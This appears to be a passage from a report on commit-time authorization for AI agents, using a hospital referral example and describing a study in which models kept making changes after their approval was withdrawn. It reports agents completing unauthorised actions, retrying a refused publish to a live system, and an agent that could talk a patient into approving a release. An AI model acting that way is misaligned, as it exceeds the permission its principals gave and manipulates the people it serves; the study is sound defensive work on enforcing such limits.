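The evidence must be current as well as complete when the service acts on it. If the hospital checks the bundle and sends the letter a second later, the patient could withdraw her approval in between. The service therefore has to check the evidence and carry out the action as one indivisible step, for instance by locking the record while it does both.

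This is harder when one organisation stores the approval and another holds the letter. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, which is valid for one exact action, works once and soon expires. The hospital uses up the reservation as it sends the letter. Once the service has issued the reservation, the patient can no longer stop the release by withdrawing her approval. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each organisation's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the hospital can act on it for at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that limit is 10.002 seconds.

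### How agents behaved when an approval changed

Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that involved making a lasting change through a service. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent, with nothing to stop it, completed the task without valid authorisation.

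| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused to process many of its requests. The three most capable models almost always respected a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for itself. Without a signal, an agent asked to justify its action could have cited, in good faith, an approval that it had read a few steps earlier but that was now out of date. Even a perfectly faithful account of its reasoning would not have revealed the problem.

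When the service made the commit-time check, no unauthorised change went through. That result was built into the experiment, because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. It shows that the software enforces the rule, not that the rule is a good one. In runs where nothing had been withdrawn, the check refused no authorised changes. In a separate timing test, Santos-Grueiro's monitor added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

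Agents sometimes continued a task after a refusal. In a test with the coding agent OpenHands, the three most capable models tried twelve times to publish code to a live system after their approval had lapsed without notice, and the service refused each time. In eleven of the runs, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate approval, as instructed. An agent that is refused the full history could also fall back on the referral letter, if it has a grant for the letter.

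### What the issuers must get right

The guarantee holds only if the services that issue the claims are honest, give each bundle a unique identifier, sign no more than one claim for each of its parts, and correctly record which version of the facts an approval applied to. If an attacker gets a false requirement into the clinic's system, the hospital will receive a valid signature on it.

As with Agenra, the policy must also list every relevant fact, including that a change of appointment requires only the letter. Commit-time authorization can also leave broad standing permissions in place, because the issuer may derive a grant for each exact action from a recorded rule that covers it. The patient's approval of "records.read" in spring could therefore still yield a valid grant for her full history in autumn.

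Santos-Grueiro designed the check for lasting changes, such as updating an account or publishing code, and excludes information that a service has already disclosed. To protect a medical file, the hospital would have to treat releasing a document as the action and run the check before the document leaves its system.

An agent's stated reason can also be the basis for a grant. If the agent tells the patient that the clinic needs her full history, and she believes it and approves the release, the approval service will issue a genuine grant. Every part of the bundle can then be valid, even though she approved the release only because of what the agent told her.
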